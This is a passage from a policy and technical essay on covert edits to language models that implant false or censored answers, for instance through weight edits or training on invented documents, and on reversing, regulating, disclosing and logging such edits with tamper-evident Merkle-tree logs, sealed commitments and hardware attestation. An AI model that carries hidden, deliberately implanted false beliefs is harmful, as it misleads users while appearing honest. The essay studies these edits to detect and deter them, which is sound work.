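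To reverse edits made in the prompt, Youssef and colleagues trained special tokens that make the model ignore whatever comes before them. Inserting these tokens between the hidden prompt and the user's question restored more than 80 percent of the original answers in several models. Training the tokens requires access to the model, which users of hosted chatbots usually lack.

### Undoing a correction

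A tool that removes every edit also removes corrections. If a company had corrected the name of the head of government and also censored survivors' accounts of a massacre, reversing both edits would restore those accounts, but the model would again name the loser of the election as head of government.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reversing only chosen edits. Its method also starts from the strongest pieces of the edited matrix, but it weakens individual numbers within them instead of discarding whole pieces. In one test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, removing the strongest pieces outright left intact only 21 percent of the edits that were meant to stay, while the selective method left 74 percent intact. It seems to work only when the number of edits is moderate.

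The inspector has to tell this method which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already found the edited facts and that someone has picked out the harmful ones. In the worked example, about 500 of the 510 facts on the detector's list would be unedited, and the few real edits could include corrections. The weights can show that something changed, often where, and sometimes which answer is new. They contain no record of the election result, the hospital's files or the official's threat, so they can't show whether the change was justified.

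Reversing an edit can restore a false answer. In one reversal test, an AlphaEdit edit had made Llama 3 say that Charles Nungesser, a French fighter pilot of the First World War, was native to Mumbai. By the researchers' measure, the reversal worked perfectly because the model went back to its original answer, the United States, but Nungesser came from Paris.

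## Who decides what is accurate: law, state pressure and company policy

An inspector may find an edit in a model's weights and even recover the old answer, but someone still has to judge which answer the evidence supports. That could be a regulator, a court, the company or a government with its own interest in the answer. Another approach is to make companies disclose who asked for an edit, without ruling on which answer is true. Each approach has supporters, and each gives a different party the chance to cheat.

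### Hidden steering as consumer deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it proposed to apply this law to companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would probably have to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one that could affect the consumer's choices.

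The FTC's argument starts with advertising. xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", for example, and Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". From claims like these, and from what people use AI for, the FTC infers an unstated promise that a system aims to give the best output that technology and resources allow. In a passage quoted by the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026), the agency describes truth and accuracy as "in many cases implicit objectives" of users' requests. In the FTC's view, a company breaks the promise if it steers the model towards a goal that users neither asked for nor would expect, whatever its reasons. According to the agency's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), such steering may be deceptive even when the company is trying to comply with a state law.

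One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the examples also include changes a company makes under political or public pressure. This would cover the invented massacre edit, at least for American users, if the company had advertised accurate answers. The FTC would only need to prove that the company deliberately steered a factual answer away from what users expected without telling them, whatever the official wanted.

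The FTC distinguishes these design decisions from hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because the technology is imperfect. Hallucinations would not in themselves break the law, though a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. On this view, the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a technical error, while the instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was a design decision.

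The distinction is sensible because it holds companies responsible for their choices and not for the limits of the technology. But those limits change, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing for the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, warns that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, which would make leaving them in place a design choice. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re*, a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute, raise a problem of proof, asking how the FTC would tell a mistake from deliberate manipulation. The agency could not tell from the answers alone. It would need the company's internal records, which it can demand in an investigation but which the company may not have kept.

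A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it does. The FTC would not accept a line buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The more a model's aims would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Under this standard, Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable in June 2026 would probably have been deceptive, because it weakened answers without telling the users who received them. The notice users see when a different model takes over a question would probably be enough.

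Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's legal analysis covers claims about AI models, not statements by them. Moriarty thinks a company could therefore build a chatbot with any politics it liked, as long as it did not claim otherwise. This makes the proposal milder than its language suggests. However, the FTC finds an implied claim of neutrality in nearly all AI marketing, so a company with a slanted chatbot could not simply stay silent about the slant.

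That implied claim is the weakest step in the argument. Moriarty points to the FTC's decision in the *International Harvester* case, about tractors that could spray hot fuel. The agency's staff argued that simply selling a product implies it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call silence about a product's danger deceptive on that basis, because the concept of deception would then have had almost no limits.

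### The executive orders and the proposal's status

The FTC took up this subject on President Trump's orders. His Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, gave the agency 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. The order's main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which Colorado has since repealed and replaced. The commission has no members from the opposing party, and its announcement (FTC, 2026) reports a 2–0 vote. The announcement also quotes the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that public comments would help the FTC advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

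The FTC's reasoning about state law reflects this origin. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so the federal law prevails. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) replies that a company could follow the state law and tell its users that it is doing so. This reply seems decisive because the FTC itself accepts adequate disclosure as a cure for deception, which would let a company obey both laws.

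On 31 August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. A final version would not bind anyone by itself. BCLP (2026), a law firm, explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. To enforce its theory, the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court.

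The government has more freedom as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these two principles into contracts. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt and similar documents, so here too the government accepts disclosure as a substitute for neutrality.

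The first principle closely resembles the truth test. The second is harder to defend because the order classes certain ideas as ideological, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some claims about these ideas are political, but others can be tested against evidence, such as whether a particular group of lenders rejects equally qualified applicants at different rates. A supplier who wanted to keep a federal contract might train a model to avoid the subject altogether. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), a joint submission from three groups that campaign for free expression and digital rights, accepts that the government may choose what it buys but objects to extending the same list of disfavoured ideas to products sold to the public.

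### Objections to the FTC as judge of truth

Groups that usually disagree opposed the FTC's proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, objects that facts and opinions are hard to separate. Anyone can establish that Ronald Reagan was the fortieth president, but historians could explain his election by citing inflation, the hostage crisis in Iran, a weak opponent or his own charm. The FTC would have to decide which of these explanations showed ideological bias. The foundation suggests that the agency would become a "Federal Truth Commission".

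Inserra and colleagues compare chatbots to news media. The *New York Times* promises "all the news that's fit to print" and Fox News once called itself "Fair & Balanced", yet few people would want a federal agency to punish either for failing to live up to its motto. The comparison is realistic, since the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of stories might deceive users. Purnell and Thierer (2026) explain in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* that even if the law only required companies to be honest about their models' politics, officials would have to judge whether each model's answers matched the politics its company declared.

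A later government could turn the same power against different views. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine a future commission that declares a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy". The Washington Legal Foundation imagines one that punishes models for praising free markets. Their agreement matters more than the number of objectors, because each group fears abuse by people with different politics.

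Sayyed, a former FTC official, supports several parts of the proposal, including the exception for hallucinations and the demand for prominent notices. But he finds it one-sided because the FTC's examples of hidden objectives are all left-wing, while a footnote exempts limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed argues that a user who runs into an undisclosed safety rule is steered away from her goal just as much as one whose answer is shaped by an undisclosed concern for equity.

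This goes slightly too far, because an open refusal, unlike a slanted answer, at least tells the user that she didn't get what she wanted. But Sayyed is right about silent safety measures, and his proposed fix is the most useful suggestion in these comments. Under it, the FTC would act against a hidden objective, whatever its politics, only if evidence showed that consumers expected something else and that the difference was material.

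The FTC has little such evidence so far. It cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't fact-check AI answers, but Sayyed points out that this only shows that people rely on the answers. It doesn't show what they believe about how companies train models. They might assume that developers balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC's suggestion that companies secretly train models to distort facts relies on one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

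Another dispute concerns the meaning of accuracy. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the FTC's warning that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* replies that removing bias makes AI systems more accurate. This is often true. Suppose a bank trains a model on decades of loan decisions by staff who turned away good applicants from one neighbourhood. The model will accurately reproduce the staff's decisions but will be worse at predicting who repays. Correcting for the staff's prejudice improves the prediction of repayment, which is what the bank needs.

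But not every such change improves accuracy. If a developer made a model deny a well-documented difference in disease rates between two groups, the answer would be wrong even if the motive was kind. The attorneys general overstate their case when they claim that no change companies make for safety or to comply with discrimination law reduces accuracy. Limits on what a model says about weapons withhold true information, though they don't make its other answers false.

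Disclosure may also fail in practice. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer, and the Washington Legal Foundation notes that so many businesses now display the warning that most people ignore it. AI companies could similarly protect themselves by stating on every page that their products may pursue hidden aims. This is a good argument against general disclaimers, but a much weaker one against a notice that appears only on the answers an edit affects.

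### What supporters reply

In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step and asks the FTC to extend it to foreign influence on models. FDD's research found that American models cite state-aligned media too often in answers about international conflicts. These outlets publish many free articles and share them widely, so models find them easily. FDD wants companies to label answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile governments, much as the FTC already requires people to disclose their connections to products they recommend.

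FDD replies to the "arbiter of truth" objection that nobody would have to decide whether the foreign source was right, because the label would give the source's origin and leave readers to judge. This works for sources, but someone would have to decide which governments count as hostile, and readers might dismiss an accurate report because of its label. Labels also would not cover the massacre edit, in which the company rewrites an answer without citing anybody.

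FDD also suggests that companies keep records of their main data sources. A company that advertises accuracy could then show what supports the claim, and the FTC would not need to add a new reporting requirement. The suggestion is modest, since advertisers in other industries already need evidence for their claims.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer free-speech objections by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial judgment. The agency has acted on this basis before, in a case against Workado over the accuracy the company claimed for a tool that detects AI-written text. A claim like that can be tested, whereas "truth-seeking" is closer to what lawyers call puffery, an advertising boast that no sensible customer takes literally.

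The comparison with newspapers also has a weakness that supporters could exploit, because critics can consult a newspaper's old issues but not a chatbot's old answers. This difference is a reason to demand more disclosure from AI companies than from newspapers, but it doesn't make the government a better judge of truth. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to achieve the balance it prefers. The court did not decide how far this principle protects the design of AI models.

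### The missing neutral baseline

Several of the FTC's critics argue that accuracy can't be the standard because no neutral model exists to compare with. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain this most fully. A model's first training teaches it statistical patterns in text, and text is an incomplete and uneven record of the world. The resulting model may ramble on without answering the question, so developers make it useful by training it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. Somebody has to choose those people and tell them what to look for. The developer therefore never has a purely factual model that the FTC could order it to restore.

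The argument is correct about models as a whole. It also exposes a mistake in Executive Order 14365, which refers to alterations to "truthful outputs" as if the outputs were truthful until a state law interfered. If a model repeats a common error from its training data, its outputs on that point were already false before any state law applied.

People can still judge whether a single answer is accurate. Every flat map of the world distorts shapes, areas or both, but a map that puts Lyon north of Paris is wrong whatever projection it uses. The three groups concede this when they write that individual facts in a model's output may be accurate or inaccurate.

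An edit to a released model is easier to judge than the model as a whole, because the assessor can compare the new answer with the old one and ask which has better support. The old version doesn't have to be neutral for this. For example, if a model named the loser of an election as the winner and the company changes the name, the official results are enough to show that the new answer is correct, whatever slant the model has on taxes or religion.

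The argument still applies when an edit changes which facts an answer includes or emphasizes. Suppose a company edits a model so that, when asked about the governing party's record, it lists five real achievements and leaves out five real failures. Every sentence in the answer would pass a fact-check, so to call the answer slanted, the assessor needs a view of what a fair summary contains. Asking the same question about the opposition would help, because the assessor could compare the answers about the two parties instead of attempting the impossible comparison with a neutral model. But the answers may differ because the parties' records really differ. The question of why Reagan won is even harder to assess because it has no obvious matching question.

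Some individual facts are also disputed, such as how many people died in the massacre. An assessor can still check whether the model reports the range of serious estimates and where they come from. The danger is that the government may be both a party to the dispute and its judge.

Courts already decide disputed facts in libel and false advertising cases without having a general power to decide what is true. Someone complains about a particular statement, each side presents evidence and the loser can appeal. Sayyed suggests a similarly narrow role for the FTC. It could act when a company makes a promise that outsiders can check, such as that its system consulted certain sources, avoided certain data or followed a stated constraint. It would not regulate the viewpoint of an essay or personal advice.

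Even this narrow rule could be abused through the choice of cases. The FTC could sue ten companies over false answers that embarrassed the president and none over false answers that flattered him, and still be right about every fact. Moriarty gives a reason to worry about consistency. Ferguson once opposed a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot on free speech grounds, although several states had accused Snap of wrongly presenting the chatbot as safe for children. The complaint is not public, so he may have had a good reason, but his new position is hard to reconcile with his earlier one. The swap test applies to regulators as well as companies.

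### China's required answers

In China the state decides what a chatbot may say about politics and history. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to make their output more accurate and reliable. They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

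TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. The provider compiles a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not. The tester draws at least 300 from each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the others. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

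The second sample has to include harmless questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. A defender of the system could say that every country limits what a mass-market product may tell people, and that China at least checks for excessive blocking and writes the limits down, so companies know what they must achieve. The defender could add that a false rumour can cause panic, and that a private company has no obvious right to decide how a nation remembers its past.

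These are advantages over a private threat from a licensing official. But the tests measure whether a model follows the rules, not whether its answers are true. If the government classes the survivors' account of a massacre as an attack on the country's image, a model passes by refusing to give it. Neither sample would catch an answer that repeats the official version. Inaccuracy is among the 31 risks, but as a concern for sensitive uses such as medical information. When measured, DeepSeek-R1 gave stock passages favourable to China on most sensitive subjects. This shows how a model trained under such rules can behave, although it can't prove that the rules caused the behaviour.

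China publishes its list of forbidden categories, but providers and regulators don't publish the specific questions and keywords. Users therefore can't look up which events a model has to avoid.

Purnell and Thierer worry that the FTC's proposal would weaken American criticism of censorship abroad. They have a point, but under the proposal an American company could keep its slanted model if it told users about the slant. Disclosure would not help a Chinese company that wanted its model to describe a forbidden event accurately.

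### Disclosure of government pressure

The Oversight Board, whose tests found more refusals to criticise repressive governments, proposes that companies disclose the requests they receive from governments and tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. The proposal, which the Board bases on international human rights law, does not require anyone to judge what is true.

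In the massacre example, a note under the answer might read "changed at the request of the licensing authority". A reader would not learn how many people died but would know to look elsewhere, and a journalist would know whom to question. There is a precedent in web search. Since 2010, Google has published figures on government requests to remove content.

The rule may not catch pressure that leaves no record. An official who wants the killings forgotten can telephone instead of writing, or forbid the company to mention the call. The company would then have to choose between breaking the law, leaving the country and misleading its users. A company may also edit the model before anyone asks, because it knows what the government likes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fear that the FTC's proposal would have this effect, because its standard is so vague that cautious companies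 may change their models to please the agency without receiving an order. Those companies would have no request to report.

Companies also can't disclose causes they don't know. If a model is reluctant to criticise one president because of a pattern in its training data, there is no government request or policy behind the refusal, and an honest company would have to admit this in its notice. The Board, which Meta set up and funds through a trust, can only make recommendations here. Its binding decisions concern content on Meta's platforms, so other AI companies are free to ignore it.

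The three digital rights groups favour another form of disclosure, the publication of system prompts. A law requiring this is more likely to survive a free speech challenge because the prompts already exist, so a company would not have to write a description of its own ideology. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. Outsiders found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump in February 2025 because xAI let users see the system prompt, although it did not promise to publish its prompts until May. But a company could still hide a change in the weights or in an output filter, which the requirement would not cover.

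The groups also suggest standard "model cards", short documents with technical facts about a model, which many developers already publish in some form. They are more cautious about compulsory benchmark scores, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. Inserra and colleagues would prefer the FTC to teach the public how to check AI answers. This would help with obvious errors, but even a careful reader would have no reason to suspect the edited massacre answer.

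### What companies promise, and what holds them to it

One argument for leaving accuracy to developers is that they know their models best and can repair a false answer within hours. Another is that users can switch if one company's model is slanted, whereas a government's mistake affects all of them at once. Sayyed adds that competition tends to limit deception when services are cheap, used constantly and compared in public, as many AI services are.

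But competition does little about an edit that users can't see, and it fails when every company needs a licence from the same government. Developers' written commitments therefore matter, as does who could enforce them.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, including that they should be honest. But outsiders will find it harder to show that a company has violated a broad value like honesty than a specific rule.

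A promise that a model will be honest also differs from a promise that the company will not tamper with the model's beliefs. If a company trained a model on thousands of invented documents about "disturbances", the model could honestly report what it had learned and still mislead everyone who asked. To rule out the massacre edit, a company would have to make a promise about its own conduct, such as that it will never knowingly implant a false claim in a public product, or that it will announce any exception.

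Promises of political even-handedness are easier to check when they come with a test. In November 2025 Anthropic released one that others can run on any model. It compares the quality of a model's replies to matching requests from opposite political sides. Releasing the test lets outsiders check Anthropic's models, but Anthropic chose the questions, and treating two sides evenly doesn't guarantee that either answer is true.

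xAI's commitment depends more heavily on the company's own definitions. Inserra and colleagues report that, in a lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law, the company argued that it trains its model to seek "objective truth" and to present facts plainly. Yet in July 2025 the same company instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Someone at xAI may sincerely have seen this as a step towards objective truth, which shows how little the phrase rules out.

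Deception law provides some enforcement. The attorneys general disagree with most of the FTC's proposal but accept that AI companies may be legally responsible for what they tell the public about their models. Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action over Snap's description of My AI as "safe and age-appropriate". Deception law works better the more specific a promise is. A court could easily decide whether xAI published every change to Grok's system prompt, as it promised in May 2025, but would struggle to decide whether Grok is "truth-seeking".

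This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Punishing every broken commitment while ignoring companies that made none would encourage the industry to promise less. Requiring a few specific commitments from every company would avoid the problem, but an agency can't do that through a policy statement.

A federal agency or a large business customer can also use a contract to require notice of changes, and cancel if it doesn't get it, though FDD complains that federal agencies still can't inspect the data behind the models they buy. Data protection law gives people some rights over false statements about themselves, as in Holmen's case, and audit laws could let outsiders check a company's claims. Otherwise, enforcement depends on embarrassing the company. That worked within days on Anthropic's hidden limit, which Anthropic had disclosed itself.

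### How the approaches compare

The approaches differ in who judges accuracy, what the public or a regulator learns, and who could misuse them. The table lists the FTC's broad proposal separately from the narrower version Sayyed suggests.

| Approach | Who judges accuracy | What the company must disclose | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | The FTC, then a court if the company resists | Any aim that users would not expect, in a prominent notice | Commissioners could pursue only models whose politics they dislike |
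| Narrow deception cases (Sayyed) | A court, one checkable promise at a time | Whatever makes the promise true | Officials could choose their targets, and companies could stop making specific promises |
| Federal purchasing rules | The agency that buys the model | Documents such as the system prompt, to the buyer | An administration could reward models that share its views |
| China's rules | State regulators, using tests that providers run | Test results and algorithm details, to the regulator | Officials can lawfully suppress true accounts |
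| Oversight Board proposals | Nobody; readers draw their own conclusions | Government requests, and the law, policy or pressure behind an answer | Officials could make threats off the record or forbid disclosure |
| Company commitments | The company | Whatever it chooses to publish | The company could reword the promise or interpret it to suit itself |

The Oversight Board's approach and the narrow deception cases complement each other. If a company had to disclose government requests and falsely stated that it had received none, a court could test that claim because it is specific. Neither approach requires an official to decide what a neutral model would say.

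The massacre edit is hardest to deal with when the official who demands it belongs to the government that enforces the rules. An FTC run by the president's allies would have little reason to sue a company for an edit that the White House had requested. A state attorney general from another party might sue, and so might a private citizen where the law allows it. A country that wants protection from its own officials therefore needs more than one body that can bring a case, and at least one should be independent of the current government.

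## Recording edits so that they cannot be hidden

A company that edits its model usually keeps some record of the change, if only in its internal messages, but it can also alter or destroy that record. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can remove, edit or regenerate ordinary training logs without leaving any sign. An edit log, which records each edit with its reason, author and effect, is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders can tell whether someone has tampered with it. Cryptographers solved much of this problem years ago for website certificates.

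### What an entry should contain

The table shows how an honest company might fill in entries for two of the invented edits.

| Field | Election edit | Massacre edit |
|---|---|---|
| Component changed | Weights | Weights |
| Old answer to a test question | Names the loser | Soldiers killed several hundred demonstrators |
| New answer | Names the winner | "Disturbances", casualties unknown |
| Stated purpose | Correct an outdated fact | Keep the operating licence |
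| Evidence | Official election result | None |
| Requester | A user who reported the error | An official at the licensing authority |
| Approver | Head of model quality | Chief executive |
| Date | 3 March | 5 March |
| Review date | Next election | None |
| Fingerprint of the resulting model | 7c1e… | b04a… |

A censor would lie in the entry for the massacre edit, since an honest entry would admit the censorship. The easiest lies would be about the edit's purpose and who requested it. The evidence field is harder to fake because outsiders can check the sources it cites. A company that called this edit a correction would have to cite a source that supports "disturbances" better than the survivors' accounts and the hospital records support the killings.

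The requester field should also state which rule the requester relied on, because an official with no law to cite may still get an answer removed by reporting it as a breach of company policy. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish how many government removal requests cite national law and how many cite Meta's own content rules.

To fill in the old and new answers, the company has to ask the same test questions before and after the edit. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a way to measure the difference for models that keep learning while in use. The company and an outside validator agree on a fixed set of questions when the validator first approves the model. For each question, they calculate:

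δ = sum over all possible answers of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer before and after the update. Suppose the model named the election's loser with probability 0.9 and the winner with probability 0.1, and the edit swaps these probabilities. Then δ is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A question whose answer probabilities stay the same adds zero. Nagaraj argues that the distance between the old and new weights is a poor substitute, since a small change in the weights can alter the answers far more than a large one.

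To save space, Nagaraj's design adds an entry only when the accumulated change passes a threshold. This suits a model that drifts a little every hour, but not deliberate edits. With a threshold of 10, the company could change the account of the massacre without triggering an entry. The company also knows what is in the agreed set, so it could confine an edit to subjects that the set leaves out. Every deliberate edit therefore needs an entry, however small its measured effect, along with test questions about the edited fact itself.

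### Making the log tamper-evident

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

Nagaraj uses this to link the versions of a model in a chain:

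hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

Wₜ stands for the weights after update t, Bₜ for the data used in that update, and ‖ for joining files end to end. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if the company later falsifies the third version, the third fingerprint and all later ones change. But a company that holds the only copy of the chain could recalculate all of it, so the change can be detected only if someone outside the company kept a fingerprint from before it.

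Checking a long chain is slow, because the checker has to go through every entry. Certificate Transparency uses a faster structure. It is a system of public logs for website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify how these logs work and note that the mechanism could record any kind of data. It arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. For a log with seven entries, the company would build one as follows:

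1. Hash each entry.
2. Join the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 and hash the result. Do the same with 3 and 4, and with 5 and 6. Entry 7 has no partner, so its fingerprint moves up unchanged.
3. Join and hash again, which gives one fingerprint for entries 1–4 and one for entries 5–7.
4. Join and hash these two to get the root, a single fingerprint that depends on all seven entries. Sign the root and publish it.

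Suppose a journalist wants to check whether entry 4 is in the log. The company sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the fingerprints of entry 3, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–7. The journalist hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the fingerprint of entry 3, then with that of 1–2, then with that of 5–7. If the final result equals the published root, the entry is in the log, and the journalist has confirmed this without needing to see the other six entries.

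A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log. A journalist who saved the root when the log had four entries has the fingerprint of entries 1–4. When the log has seven entries, the company sends the fingerprint of entries 5–7, and the journalist checks that the two fingerprints combine into the new root. They would not combine into it if the company had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime.

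These proofs stay small because each new level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one fingerprint to a proof. For n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂(n) fingerprints, rounded up. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log with a million entries needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A company that made an edit every minute would take nearly two years to reach a million entries. A consistency proof can need one more fingerprint. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof, which is more than the 864 bytes that 27 fingerprints would take up but still small.

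The company could still keep two logs, one for regulators and one for the public, each consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy outside their specification. The usual remedy is independent witnesses. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots it signed before. A single witness can confirm that the company never rewrites the log, but several are needed to catch a company that shows different logs to different people. According to *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses' signatures, a user's software can check that enough witnesses have signed before it accepts an inclusion proof.

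Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the software requires ten signatures. Two conflicting logs would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. This works only if the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 devices looked after by trusted custodians, but one team is responsible for all of them, and the article calls for more organisations to take part. In the massacre example, witnesses who all lived under the same government would offer little protection.

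### Sealed entries for dangerous subjects

A public entry about the pathogen edit would tell an attacker which laboratory step matters. The company can publish a commitment instead, a fingerprint that later proves what a sealed record said without revealing it today:

C = Hash(r ‖ entry)

Here r is a long random number that the company keeps with the entry. Without it, an attacker who knew the standard wording of entries could hash 10,000 likely subjects in a fraction of a second and see which one matched C. If r is 32 bytes long, the attacker would also have to find the right number among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Next to the commitment, the company publishes the date, the component changed, a broad category such as "biological weapons" and the review date. Authorised reviewers can read the entry itself. When the company later reveals r and the entry, anyone can hash them and compare the result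 with C.

People already use logs in this way for other secrets. The listed uses of Sigsum, a system for logging signed fingerprints, include the delayed publication of software vulnerabilities. A researcher can log a report's fingerprint to establish its date and content, and withhold the report itself while the software's maker repairs the fault.

American courts have an even more similar problem, because they often approve electronic surveillance in sealed cases and forbid technology companies to tell the people affected. One judge suggested that courts publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each case. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stronger version, in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they do. They can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a statement about a secret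 is true without revealing the secret. An AI company could use this method to prove that each of its sealed entries names an approver and has a review date within a year.

Frankle and colleagues also let the court system choose how specific such statements are. Another part of their design lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and they found it efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. AI companies could use the same technique to publish the total number of edits a government had demanded from them, without revealing which company received which demand.

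Even a sealed entry's category and date can hint at its subject. If a company seals a biology entry the day after a journal publishes a paper on a particular virus, an attacker can guess that the entry concerns that virus. Publishing sealed entries in monthly batches would make such guesses harder.

The greater danger is that a company seals an entry to hide censorship. Strict rules alone don't prevent this, as court files show. Nora Freeman Engstrom and others explain, in a study whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, that anyone asking an American court to seal a record must show a compelling interest, and that the court must justify its decision document by document. Yet Benham (2023), in *Secrecy and Transparency in Substantive Due Process Litigation*, describes a Louisiana case in which the court's sealing orders covered a grand jury report that Amazon was selling as a book. Sealing can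 also hide a danger from the people it threatens. In *Aleksich v. Remington Arms*, a Montana lawsuit from 1991, the complaint alleged that a rifle tended to fire unexpectedly and that its maker knew or should have known. In 2012, a judge ordered part of the sealed file opened.

The public part of an edit log would at least show when a company seals many entries. If it normally seals four biology entries a month and then seals 19 in the month before an election, journalists can ask why. They can also compare the stated category with the model's answers, since a "biology" entry should not coincide with a change in what the model says about a massacre.

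Reviewers could also open sealed entries at random. Suppose a company has sealed 200 entries in a year, ten of which hide censorship, and reviewers open 30. They have about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one entry hides censorship, the chance falls to 15 percent. Sampling would therefore probably catch a company that routinely seals improper edits, but it would probably miss a single improper edit, such as the one about the massacre. It would help to open every sealed entry automatically on its review date unless a reviewer agrees to extend the secrecy.

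### Tying the log to the model that answers

A company could keep a flawless log of one model and run another. To rule this out, users need attestation, which is proof that the model answering them is the one named in the log.

A digital signature is most of what people need to detect hidden edits to a model they download. The developer hashes the files that hold the weights and signs the hash, and anyone with the files can repeat the calculation to check that the hashes match. This takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can process it in about 140 seconds. If someone changes the files after the developer signs the hash, the check fails. But a valid signature only identifies who signed the files, so a malicious editor can still tamper with a model and sign it under their own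 name.

*Atlas* (2025) extends signing to the steps that produced a model. Software on the machines that process the data or train the model signs a statement about each dataset, model and change, and sends it to an append-only log. Someone who downloads a supposedly improved news summariser could then have a checking service compare the uploader's account of the training with the log. This check is only as reliable as the software that signs the statements, so whoever controls the machines must be unable to alter that software.

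Users of a hosted model never see the weights, so they can't check a signature. One option is secure hardware. A special processor calculates the fingerprint of the software and weights as it loads them, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An app on the user's phone sends the question only if the fingerprint is in the log. Apple announced a system like this in 2024 for the servers that run its larger AI models.

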